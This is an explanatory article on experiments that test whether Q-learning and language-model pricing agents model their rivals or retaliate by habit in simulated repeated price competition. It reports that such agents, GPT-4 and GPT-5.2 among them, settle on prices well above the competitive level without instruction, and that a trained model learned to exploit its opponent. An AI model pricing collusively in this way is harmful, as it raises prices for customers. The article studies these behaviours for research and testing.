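# Testing whether a pricing agent models its rival or only retaliates by habit

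## Pricing agents and the price-war pattern

A pricing agent is a program that sets a seller's price and adjusts it in response to sales and rivals' prices. Hotels and airlines have used simple versions for decades, and online sellers later adopted them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count showing that more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing by 2015. The newest kind of agent runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial blueprints in which such an agent connects to a shop's catalogue, stock and pricing systems and prepares price changes for a person to approve.

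In simulated markets, when one agent cuts its price, the other often cuts its own, and prices stay low for a few periods before rising again. The second agent's cut looks like retaliation. It may be only a fixed reaction to low prices, learned in training and triggered regardless of what it will achieve, or the agent may predict how its rival will respond to each price it could charge and choose on that basis. Both can produce the same price chart, so telling them apart takes experiments, most of which use one small model market.

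### Two firms and two benchmark prices

Economists call the model repeated Bertrand competition, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Two firms sell similar products. In every period both choose a price at the same moment, customers respond, and each firm collects its profit. Then they do it again, with past prices in view. The products are close substitutes but not identical, so the cheaper firm takes most of the customers without taking all of them. A formula known as logit demand gives the quantity that firm i sells:

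qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here pᵢ is the firm's price and aᵢ is the quality of its product. The last term in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The parameter μ measures how different the two products are to customers; as it approaches zero, a tiny price gap decides who gets the sale. Profit is (pᵢ − c)qᵢ, where c is the cost of one unit. The standard setting, from Calvano and colleagues, has quality 2 for both firms, cost 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0.

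The competitive benchmark is the one-shot Nash price, about 1.47, at which neither firm could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The joint-monopoly price, about 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximize their combined profit. The formula gives each firm a profit of about 0.223 per period at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

Both firms would do better at 1.92, but each can gain by undercutting the other. If one drops to 1.66 while the other stays, the cheaper firm sells to about 62 percent of the market instead of 36, and its profit for that period rises from 0.337 to about 0.412. The other firm's profit falls to about 0.20, less than it would earn at the Nash price. The incentive to undercut grows with more sellers. Lee (2026) calculates in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that in a four-firm version of the market, a firm undercutting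 the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

If the firms met only once, this reasoning would take them both down to 1.47. When they meet repeatedly, a cut today can reduce profit later. Suppose the rival answers a cut by charging the Nash price forever, a strategy economists call grim trigger. The firm that cut can then do no better than charge the Nash price too, so it gains about 0.074 once and loses about 0.115 in every later period. Whether the cut is profitable overall depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the firm gives to profit one period later relative to profit now. Calvano and colleagues put the break-even point at a δ of roughly 0.4. Their agents use 0.95, so this threat would be more than strong enough to hold the price up if the agents carried it out.

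Two scales show where a market has ended up between the benchmarks. Both run from 0 at the one-shot competitive level to 1 at the joint-monopoly level. The collusion index uses average price, and the profit gain uses average profit:

collusion index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The collusion index and the profit gain can give different results. If prices climb well past the monopoly level, the index goes above 1 while the profit gain falls, because customers stop buying.

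### How a Q-learning agent sets its price

Calvano and colleagues' agents find their prices by trial and error using Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each state. An agent can charge any of 15 evenly spaced prices, from about 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. The cell Q(s, a) holds an estimate of the total discounted profit, now and later, from charging price a in state s.

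After each period the agent updates one cell, the one it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in row s′]

In this rule π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the paper's main experiment. Suppose the cell for cutting to 1.66 when both firms last charged 1.93 has a value of 6.80. The agent cuts and earns 0.41. The best cell in the new state is worth only 6.30, because low prices have tended to follow that state. The new entry is 0.85 × 6.80 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 6.30), or about 6.74, so the cut is now valued slightly lower than before. The rule contains no forecast of the rival, whose behavior affects the table only through the profits and states that follow the agent's price choices.

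Each agent picks many of its prices at random for a long time, because it would learn little about the other prices if it always picked the highest cell. The probability of a random price in period t is e^(−βt). With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the main experiment's value, every price is random at the start, about two in three are random after 100,000 periods, and fewer than one in fifty are after a million. A session ends once both agents' best prices in every state have stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods, which takes from about 400,000 periods to several million.

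Across 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, the average profit gain was 0.85. Nobody had instructed the agents to keep prices high, and they could communicate only through the prices themselves. In 28 percent of sessions both agents settled on the same price, in 37 percent each held a different constant price, and in the rest prices cycled.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion as economists use the word, because the agents might have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Economists look for a scheme that rewards firms for keeping the price up and punishes them for cutting it, and Calvano and colleagues devised an impulse-response test to find one. They let play settle, then override one agent for a single period and make it charge the price that would earn the most in that period against its rival's current price. The rival keeps using its own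 table. From the next period the overridden agent goes back to its table, and the experimenters record both prices.

On average, the rival's price dropped immediately, and then both prices rose step by step to their previous levels. When both agents had settled on 1.78, for instance, the rival's next price was about 13 percent lower, near 1.54. Most episodes ended within five to seven periods.

The main reason for calling the rival's response punishment was that the initial price cut was unprofitable. In more than 95 percent of cases, the agent that cut its price earned less discounted profit than if it had held its price, typically 3 or 4 percent less, though this result applies only to a brief cut, not to the best undercutting strategy available. Punishment was also harsher in settings where agents earned more, with a correlation of 0.76 between the size of the rival's cut and the profit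 gain across the range of learning and exploration rates that the paper covers. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, ended up close to the Nash price.

After a small forced price cut, both agents went even lower in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this also suggests punishment, because a system merely settling back to rest would be unlikely to move further away first. The drop is evidence against a smooth drift back, but not against a table whose entries happen to lower prices before raising them.

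They also noticed that the overridden agent, once free, did not return straight to its old price, even though its rival had still been charging a high price the period before. They took this to mean that the agent must be anticipating the punishment. This is about as close as the 2020 paper comes to attributing a prediction to an agent, but the observation is weak evidence for one. The agent's state at that moment is a specific pair of prices, one low and one high, and an entry for that pair, formed during the many price wars of training, would produce the same move.

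### 1,024 pairs with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market to check whether a punishment mechanism explains the pattern. Much of the evidence on Q-learning agents below comes from their October 2026 audit. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents separately for two million periods each, with the same 15 prices, learning rate and δ of 0.95. They then froze each agent's policy, which is its rule for setting prices, by switching off learning and random exploration. An agent with a frozen policy looks up the row for the current state and charges the price with the highest value.

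Freezing an agent means it can only do what its table already contained. If it kept learning during a test, it might acquire the behaviour the test is meant to detect. Two frozen agents with 225 possible states also form a fully determined system, so the researchers could calculate exactly where any starting point leads instead of estimating it from samples.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped every pair after the same number of periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues ran each session without a break until the policies were stable. This difference might have mattered, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs in the original way, and the drop and return appeared in all five. Five pairs is a small sample, but the main population shows little sign of being unusual. Its average collusion index was 0.668, which means prices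 settled on average about two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

After one agent was forced to cut its price for one period, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.303 on average from a starting level of 1.775. In 1,006 pairs, or 98.2 percent, both agents returned to their earlier play. For 60 percent of pairs this meant the same two prices as before, and for the others the same repeating cycle. The return took 4.7 periods on average. The impulse-response pattern is therefore clear, but its meaning is in doubt, particularly because a forced price rise also sets off a price war.

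### An agent that keeps notes

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same market; the latest version of their paper dates from August 2026. Their agent has no table and needs no training in the market. In each of 300 periods, the program that runs the experiment sends the model a fresh prompt and reads a price out of the reply. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the prompt has to supply all of its memory. It contains:

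- the goal, which is to maximise the user's profit in the long run;
- the unit cost and a ceiling above which no customer would buy;
- both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, with the agent's own sales and profits;
- two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the model wrote in the previous period.

The model then writes out its reasoning, rewrites both files and sets a price. It is never given the demand formula, and nothing in the prompt reveals that the rival is a program. The two agents cannot exchange messages.

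When a GPT-4 agent was the only seller in the market, it settled on the best price in all 12 runs with its two files of notes intact, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers wiped both files after every period. Unlike a Q-table, the files also contain a written plan that an experimenter can read and replace when trying to explain a price.

Fish and colleagues used two versions of the instructions. P1 repeats that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while P2 encourages riskier experiments and mentions that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. In the main experiment, with 21 runs of GPT-4 agents for each version, both led to prices above the Nash level, and prices were higher under P1.

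Those runs date from late 2023 and early 2024. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released two months earlier. Over the last 50 periods, the mean price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. Profit averaged 27.19, compared with 22.29 at the Nash price and 33.75 at the monopoly price (these profit figures are scaled up by 100 relative to those above). The collusion index was therefore about 0.7, but the profit gain was only about 0.43. This gap, along with a mean price well above the median, is consistent with a few runs in which the agents priced above the monopoly level and lost customers. Prices were still above the competitive level after two years of progress in the models.

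This behavior varies across language models. Lee ran four-firm markets in September 2026 using the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning set to the minimum. When all four firms used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 in Claude markets, 0.72 in Gemini markets and 0.24 in DeepSeek markets. GPT markets captured none of the monopoly profit. The cause was prices that drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, rather than competition between the firms.

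The set-up around the model also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues tested agents built like those of Fish and colleagues, which see the raw history of both firms' prices and name one price each period. These agents kept prices high even when the two products were identical. Other agents received only a summary of past results every 25 periods and answered with a probability distribution over possible prices. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves.

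## Two explanations of retaliation and where their predictions differ

A Q-table with 225 rows is too big to follow by hand, so it helps to compare the two explanations in a market with only two prices, High and Low. Play otherwise works as before, and a firm's profit depends on both prices:

| | Rival charges High | Rival charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges High | 10 | 2 |
| Firm charges Low | 15 | 5 |

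In any single period, a firm earns more by choosing Low whatever its rival does, because 15 beats 10 and 5 beats 2. If both firms reason this way, they earn 5 each, though they could have earned 10 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### When retaliation deters a cut

Suppose both firms are charging High and the rival uses grim trigger, so that one cut brings Low forever. A firm that holds its price earns

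10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

A firm that cuts gets 15 once, after which both firms charge Low:

15 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

Holding is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 10δ, or

δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 0.5

The numerator is the immediate gain from cutting the price, and the denominator is the gap between the profit from undercutting and the profit in a price war. When δ is 0.9, holding the price is worth 100 and cutting it only 60, but at 0.3 holding is worth about 14.3 and cutting about 17.1, so even the threat of a permanent price war doesn't deter cutting.

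Milder retaliation deters price cuts only if firms are more patient. Under tit-for-tat, a firm copies its rival's last price. The rival can cut its price, earn 2 for one period while the firm copies the cut, and then return to earning 10. The cut gains 5 now and loses 8 a period later, so it is profitable unless δ is at least 5/8, or 0.625. The 0.5 threshold therefore applies only to permanent retaliation.

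### Two procedures, one price record

In conditioned retaliation, the agent looks at last period's prices and sets a low price if the rival's price matches a trigger that training or a programmer has tied to that response. It does not estimate what the low price will achieve. Tit-for-tat is the simplest case, with Low as the trigger.

An agent that models its opponent draws on more information: the prices so far, anything else it has learned about the rival, its own profit figures and its discount factor δ. It uses these to estimate how the rival will act, including how the rival will react to each price the agent might charge. The agent then predicts the total discounted profit from each of those prices and charges the one with the highest total. New evidence about the rival can change the estimate, and therefore the price, even if last period's prices were the same. This is instrumental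 reasoning because the agent chooses a price for its predicted result, so an agent that wrote down an accurate forecast and then ignored it would not qualify.

The two procedures can still produce identical price records. Suppose a rival copies the agent's last price, except that after an unprovoked cut of its own, it ignores a single Low from the agent. An experimenter forces this rival to cut in period 3.

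| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | High | High | Low (forced) | High | High | High |
| Agent | High | High | High | Low | High | High |

A tit-for-tat agent produces the bottom row by copying. A planner that has the rival's rule and a δ of 0.9 also produces it. In period 4, the planner calculates that Low will earn 15 without a response from the rival, for a total of 15 + 0.9 × 100 = 105, while High is worth 100. From period 5, the rival would respond to Low, so the planner returns to High. The planner cut its price once to gain an extra 5 when the rival would not respond, though the cut looks like punishment on a chart.

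Without the exception, the rival plays ordinary tit-for-tat and copies any Low. For the planner, Low in period 4 is then worth 15 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 100 = 97.8, which is less than the 100 from staying at High, so it stays at High and the episode ends. The reflex still charges Low. Its rival copies that a period later, just as the agent returns to High, and the two firms take turns undercutting each other forever. The reflex earns about 88 from period 4 on. The two agents behave identically in the first six periods of the table, but they diverge as soon as the rival's rule changes, provided the planner knows about the change.

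### Sensitive to consequences in training or at choice

Q-learning complicates this contrast because profits shape the Q-table. If retaliation had lost money throughout training, its entries would have fallen and the agent would have stopped retaliating. The agent's behavior is therefore sensitive to consequences through training. Behavior that is sensitive to consequences when the agent chooses changes as soon as the agent has information that an action will have different results, before it tries the action again.

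Suppose a Q-learning agent has trained against a tit-for-tat rival with δ at 0.9 until its table is accurate. In the row for "both charged High", the entry for High is 100 and the entry for Low is 97.8. Then the profit from undercutting doubles, from 15 to 30. A planner given the new figure can calculate that cutting once and then returning to High is now worth 112.8, so it cuts in the next period. The Q-learning agent still compares 100 with 97.8 and charges High.

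Putting the new figure into the table is hard because the table holds only the sum, 97.8, and not its two parts, 15 from the cut itself and 82.8 from everything afterwards. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, make the general point that a stored value lacks the breakdown that would show which part to revise, so the agent has to act and get an unexpected result before the value can change. They distinguish model-free learning, which includes Q-learning and stores values like these, from model-based learning, which stores a map of what leads to what and calculates values from it when they are needed.

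A Q-value is a prediction of the total profit that will follow an action, but only for one particular rival and one particular δ, and nothing in it represents the rival's next move. Instrumental reasoning requires the choice to change when the prediction or the goal changes, and neither can change in a Q-table that has stopped learning.

Training can also produce behavior that looks much more strategic than a price war. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model, the "shaper", to steer another model's learning in repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learners, each treating the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, settled on mutual defection, the equivalent of both charging Low, but the shaper exploited its opponent. It answered with a single word fragment per round and wrote out no reasoning.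 Training adjusted its parameters only after it had played through several of the opponent's updates, based on the total reward. The shaper's success could reflect either a model of the opponent inside the network or only a good set of responses to the running tally of past moves in its prompt.

### A test designed for habits

Psychologists have asked the same question about rats, namely whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food or because pressing has produced food before. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then put some rats off the food earned by pressing and others off the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson,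 2005) describes the method as pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes a rat ill. Afterwards, Adams and Dickinson gave the rats access to the levers again, but pressing them produced nothing.

Rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Pressing the lever had never brought these rats food they disliked, so a bad experience of pressing could not explain the drop. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned separately about the food. Withholding food during the test, a procedure called extinction, was essential because ordinary trial and error would soon have reduced the pressing if the unpleasant food had arrived after each press.

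Drummond and Niv describe experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed less once the food had lost its value, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. This is the standard picture of a habit, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to the outcome's value even after extensive training.

A failure on this test is harder to interpret than a success. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, for a sucrose solution. After illness had devalued the sucrose, the rats performed the second action, the one just before the reward, less often, but they performed the first as often as a comparison group did. The first action looked like a habit. In a further experiment, however, rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test did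 reduce the first action. The rats had been able to adjust it but had lacked the relevant experience of the sucrose. Similarly, a pricing agent that ignores a change in its rival may have no model of the rival, or it may never have received information about the change.

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what it leads to and the subject wants that outcome at the time. Devaluation tests whether the action depends on current wants. To test whether the subject knows what pressing leads to, experimenters make the food equally available with and without a press and see whether pressing declines. In pricing, changing δ or the profit figures corresponds to devaluation, while replacing the rival changes what each price leads to.

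An agent can pass one of these and fail the other. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) analyses a method called the successor representation, which stores how often each situation is likely to follow from the present one and multiplies these frequencies by current rewards. In the High/Low market, an agent using this method would have stored that a cut leads to one period of undercutting, one of being undercut and then High prices again. It could adjust without retraining if the profit from undercutting doubled, but it would go on using the old sequence if a new rival reacted differently. Adjusting its price correctly to new profits therefore doesn't show that an agent can revise its estimate of the rival.

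Psychologists have also looked for planning while subjects are still learning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave 17 people a two-step task of about 200 rounds. Each round began with a choice between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70 percent of the time and to the other symbol's screen otherwise. Each second screen offered two more options, whose chances of paying out drifted over the session.

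The two explanations predict different choices after a symbol leads to the wrong screen and the person then wins money. Simple reinforcement makes people more likely to choose the same symbol again, because it ended in a win. Someone who uses the 70 percent rule should be more likely to switch, because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. Daw and colleagues found both tendencies, in the group as a whole and in many individuals. In their best-fitting model, the typical person's choices gave about 61 percent weight to stored values and 39 percent to planning. The equivalent in pricing would be a price cut that was profitable only because the rival, unusually, failed to react. Reinforcement favors cutting again, whereas an agent with a good estimate of the rival would treat the lapse as a fluke. Since people showed both tendencies, we shouldn't expect every pricing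 agent to show only one.

### High prices without retaliation

Some agents keep prices high without either procedure, because they never retaliate. In *Algorithmic collusion*, a follow-up to their 2020 study, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine when rewards and punishments keep prices high, and spurious when the agents have merely missed a chance to earn more by undercutting.

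They produced the spurious kind by changing how Q-learning agents explore. Some agents explored at random, as in the earlier study. Others started with every table entry set far too high and always chose the price with the highest entry. Each price they tried earned less than its entry, so the entry fell and the agent moved on to another price, until the estimates matched the profits it was getting. The products were identical, one unit cost 1, and customers would pay up to 2. When the agents had no memory of past prices, the random explorers almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The agents with inflated starting values settled well above cost, even though without memory they could not punish a rival. Their prices also stayed high when they had a memory but a δ close to zero, so that future punishment hardly counted. Forced price cuts set off no punishment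 in either case.

Correlated learning can produce the same result. In the High/Low market, suppose each agent records only the average profit from each of its own prices, and its rival happens to charge the same price in a fraction m of periods. High then earns 2 + 8m on average and Low earns 15 − 10m. If the two firms choose independently by coin toss, m is 0.5 and Low looks better, at 10 against 6. High looks better once m exceeds 13/18, or about 72 percent, because the agent is then mostly comparing "both High" with "both Low" and seldom sees what it would earn by cutting its price alone.

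In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied bandit algorithms, which learn from their own past rewards which action earns the most. The bandits had no information about the rival's prices and didn't know a rival existed. When both firms used the same kind of deterministic bandit algorithm, they always ended up at the high price, because identical programs with identical histories keep making the same move. When both kept choosing at random some of the time, high prices never lasted. When the randomness faded over time, whether they reached high prices depended on chance events in early play. Douglas and colleagues use the term naive collusion for high prices reached without any knowledge of the rival.

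Q-learning agents with a memory can get stuck in a similar way. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that this happens with positive probability, and gives an explicit lower bound, even if every entry in the table starts at zero. Suppose both firms happen to charge High every time while they are experimenting. The entry for High rises above zero because High earns a profit, and the entry for Low stays at zero because nobody has tried it. When experimentation ends, both agents go on charging High. The same argument works for Low, so the outcome depends on the path exploration happens to take. The paper calls a learned policy "naive collusion" if it holds the high price without punishing cuts. Such a policy is not an equilibrium unless the high price was already the competitive one, because a rival could profit by undercutting. Grim trigger, which some learned tables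 also produce, is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough.

Researchers still dispute how much of the evidence from the original Q-learning market is of this kind. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that agents that train together estimate the value of each price while the rival is also experimenting, and that these estimates stay wrong after the experiments stop. He reports that, contrary to the 2020 study's finding, agents without memory also reach prices well above the competitive level in that market, and that the apparent punishments are a by-product of learning and do not cause the high prices. If Lambin is right, even a clear price drop after a forced cut would be weak evidence about why prices were high beforehand. A stronger check is whether the best available undercutting plan would have raised profits against that particular rival.

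High prices can also persist without threats when neither firm could gain by switching to a different algorithm. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a proof of this by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues. In the proof, one firm draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution that favors high ones and never reacts to its rival. The other uses a no-regret learning algorithm, meaning that in hindsight it could not have earned more by replacing one price it charged with another.

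### Trying the tests on agents whose workings are known

A test can mislead even when its logic seems sound, as the two-step task did. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated agents they had programmed themselves, so they knew how each one made its choices. In a simplified version of the task, where planning earned more than in the original, an agent that only reinforced successful choices showed the pattern that researchers had taken as the mark of planning. Correcting the statistics fixed this, but another agent still looked like a planner under the corrected analysis. It had learned a fixed rule linking the last round's events to the next choice, such as "after a win on this screen, pick that symbol".

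*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes one remedy, a version of the task in which the usual and unusual routes to each screen swap from time to time. After a swap, a fixed rule for choosing symbols based on previous wins stops working, but a planner can update its map of the routes. For pricing agents, this favors tests that change how the rival reacts over tests that only vary the rival's prices.

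Pricing tests need the same kind of calibration with at least three agents. The planner should receive the rival's exact rule, so that a poor estimate of the rival cannot cause a failure. If the planner's price doesn't change when the experimenter expects it to, the test cannot detect planning. For example, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.7 in the High/Low market would leave a planner at High against both grim trigger and tit-for-tat, because 0.7 is above both thresholds. If an unknown agent also stayed at High, the experimenter could not tell whether it was planning.

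A hand-built reflex agent shows how much of a good score is possible without prediction. The third agent should pick its prices at random. Against a rival that always charges High, a planner earns 15 per period, a tit-for-tat agent earns 10, and an agent that chooses between the two prices by coin toss earns 12.5, so a profit above 10 does not by itself show planning.

### Testing with learning switched off

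Freezing an agent's policy serves the same purpose as testing rats in extinction, which is to prevent new learning during the test. The Q-learning agent described earlier had entries of 100 for High and 97.8 for Low when the profit from undercutting rose to 30. If it keeps learning at a rate of 0.15 and makes one exploratory cut, the entry for Low becomes 0.85 × 97.8 + 0.15 × 112.8, or 100.05. Low now has the higher value, so the agent will choose it the next time both firms have charged High. Someone who looked only at the later prices might mistake the agent for a planner. The rival needs to be frozen too, because the best reply to it may change during the test if it keeps learning.

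A Q-table whose only input is last period's prices receives no information about δ or a new rival, so once frozen it cannot pass a test that depends on that information. For these agents, it is more informative to measure how the table responds to unfamiliar situations and how much profit it misses. Separate runs with learning on can measure how quickly the agent adapts, but that adaptation should not be counted as foresight.

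A language model agent can keep learning after training is switched off. Its parameters stay fixed, but agents like those of Fish and colleagues can still learn by trial and error because their price history and notes keep changing. The fairest evidence is therefore the first price the agent sets after receiving the new information and before seeing any result of the change. Russek and colleagues stress the same feature in animal experiments, where a correct choice on the first trial, or without feedback, suggests an internal model.

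The table lists the predicted results of each test. The last column covers agents that hold prices high without retaliating because they have not discovered that undercutting is profitable. The predictions for opponent modelling assume that the agent has accurate information about the rival, including any change the experimenter makes.

| Test | Conditioned retaliation | Opponent modelling | No retaliation, undercutting missed |
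|---|---|---|---|
| Force the rival to cut its price once | Price falls, whatever the reply will achieve | Price falls only if that raises predicted profit | Price stays high |
| Replace the rival with one that always charges High | Price stays high, because nothing triggers a cut | Agent undercuts | Price stays high |
| Force a cut of unfamiliar size | Reply depends on how closely the cut matches a learned trigger | Reply depends on what each possible price is predicted to earn | Price stays high |
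| Force the rival to raise its price | Price falls if training happened to tie a cut to that situation | Price falls only if that raises predicted profit | Price stays high |
| Calculate the best response to the agent's own rival | Agent may miss profit, especially off-path | Agent misses little or nothing | Agent misses the profit from undercutting |
| Lower δ past the rival's threshold (0.5 for permanent retaliation), without retraining | No change | Agent starts to undercut | No change |
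| Change the agent's notes or information about how the rival reacts | No change, unless the edit touches the trigger | Price moves as the new prediction implies | No change |

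## Replacing the rival with one that does not react, or with a stranger

The most direct test is to change the rival and keep everything else the same. An agent that models its opponent should price differently when the opponent's rule changes, if it can detect the change, whereas an agent that retaliates by habit will respond to any rival in the same way. Researchers have replaced the original rival with scripted competitors, whose rules they know exactly, and with agents that learned to price elsewhere.

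### A rival whose price never moves

This example uses the High/Low market again, with a competitor that always charges the same price. The table shows the average profit per period of five simple agents once play has settled.

| Agent | Rival fixed at Low | Rival fixed at High |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows the rival is fixed | 5 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 10 |
| Always High | 2 | 10 |
| Always Low | 5 | 15 |
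| Coin toss | 3.5 | 12.5 |

Fixing the rival at Low does little to distinguish a tit-for-tat agent from a planner, because both charge Low. The tit-for-tat agent is copying its rival, whereas the planner prefers earning 5 to earning 2. Fixing the rival at High does distinguish them, because the tit-for-tat agent copies High and keeps earning 10, while the planner charges Low and earns 15. Since the rival never reacts, Low is the better price in every period whatever the discount factor δ, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how much the agent cares about the future.

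The agent that always charges Low does no reasoning, yet it scores as well as the planner. A profit of 15 therefore counts as evidence only if the same agent charged High against its usual rival and dropped to Low after the replacement.

In the full market with logit demand, the size of the undercut also helps show whether the agent is modeling its rival. If the rival's price is fixed at the monopoly level of 1.92, the best reply is about 1.66. An agent that habitually prices a cent or two below the rival's last price would also undercut, but it would miss most of the gain.

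### Why a planner might not cut its price

A rival fixed at High and a grim-trigger rival, which punishes one cut forever, look exactly alike until the agent cuts. Both have charged High in every period on record. Suppose a planner with a δ of 0.9 believes that the rival is fixed with probability q and otherwise plays grim trigger. Staying at High is worth 100 in either case. A cut is worth 15/(1 − 0.9) = 150 against the fixed rival, but only 15 + 0.9 × 50 = 60 against the punisher. Cutting pays if

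150q + 60(1 − q) > 100, which means q > 4/9

A planner that puts the probability of a fixed rival below 4/9 will stay at High indefinitely and earn 10 per period, just like the reflex. It therefore fails the test even though it is using a model of its rival.

How sure the planner must be that its rival is fixed before it tries a price cut depends on what else the rival might be. If the alternative is tit-for-tat, the planner can cut once, go back to High and watch what happens. Against tit-for-tat, this is worth 97.8, compared with 100 for never cutting. Against a fixed rival, it is worth 15 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 150 = 145.5, so the planner should try it if the chance of a fixed rival is above about 5 percent. A failure to probe is much more suspicious when the agent has reason to think its rival forgives.

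The experimenter can remove the ambiguity by giving the agent a record of earlier cuts that drew no reaction. One such cut rules out a rival that punishes every time, but not one that sometimes misses a cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the grim-trigger threshold for a rival that detects a cut only with probability ρ. With the High/Low profits, the formula reduces to δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). At a δ of 0.9, a rival that detects one cut in nine is enough to deter cutting, yet it would miss 26 cuts in a row about 5 percent of the time. The record should therefore probably contain two or three dozen unanswered cuts.

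If a record like this shows the agent's own past price cuts, each with a profit of 15 beside it, reinforcement of a profitable action could explain the next cut. A better record shows how the rival treated another seller and leaves out the profits. Telling the agent that the rival's price is fixed also avoids the problem, but this works only if the agent is a language model.

### Immediate adjustment and slow unlearning

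A Q-learning agent that keeps learning can still discover that its rival is fixed, but in a different way. When both firms have just charged High, the table of the agent trained against tit-for-tat in the previous section holds 100 for High and 97.8 for Low. If a rival fixed at High replaces tit-for-tat, the agent charges High and earns 10 as long as it follows its highest entry, and each update leaves that entry at 100. It can learn something new only when it cuts its price in a random exploratory move.

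The agent doesn't learn anything from its first exploratory cut either. It earns 15, as it did in training, and arrives in a state whose best entry is still 92, a value it learned when punishment followed a cut. The new entry for Low is 0.85 × 97.8 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.9 × 92), which is 97.8 again. The lack of punishment first affects the agent's earnings one period later, when it charges High and earns 10 instead of 2. That raises the 92, which is in a different row, to 93.2. The entry for Low starts to rise with the second cut. If the agent goes back to High after each cut, Low overtakes High on the eighth. If the agent explores in one period out of 50 and chooses Low in half of those, eight cuts take about 800 periods.

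A planner that knows the rival is fixed cuts its price in the next period, without first having to experience any profitable cuts. A useful measure is therefore how many profitable cuts an agent has to experience before it switches.

### Trained Q-learning agents against scripted rivals

In their audit of 1,024 pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested all 2,048 frozen agents against nine scripted rivals. They ran a separate 50-period comparison with three of these rivals: grim trigger, one fixed at the Nash price and one fixed at the monopoly price.

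The starting prices matter in this comparison. If play begins from random prices, the grim-trigger rival usually treats the agent's first price as a cut and charges the Nash price from then on. It then behaves just like the rival fixed at Nash, so an agent that treats the two alike is not making a mistake. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore started play at the cooperative price, so that the grim-trigger rival would cooperate from the start and continue unless the agent cut its price.

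Within four periods, 1,577 of the agents, or 77 percent, undercut the punisher. They set off the permanent price war and never returned to cooperation. Four of five agents trained with the original stopping rule did the same. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of the opponent.

The 77 percent figure alone doesn't quite establish this. A punisher that has not yet punished looks like a rival with a fixed high price, and the agents had no information to the contrary. When both firms start at the monopoly price and δ is 0.95, a planner would also cut its price if it thought the chance of facing a fixed-price rival was above roughly 58 percent. The figure does count against a general tit-for-tat reflex, because a tit-for-tat agent would have matched the punisher's high price and kept it forever.

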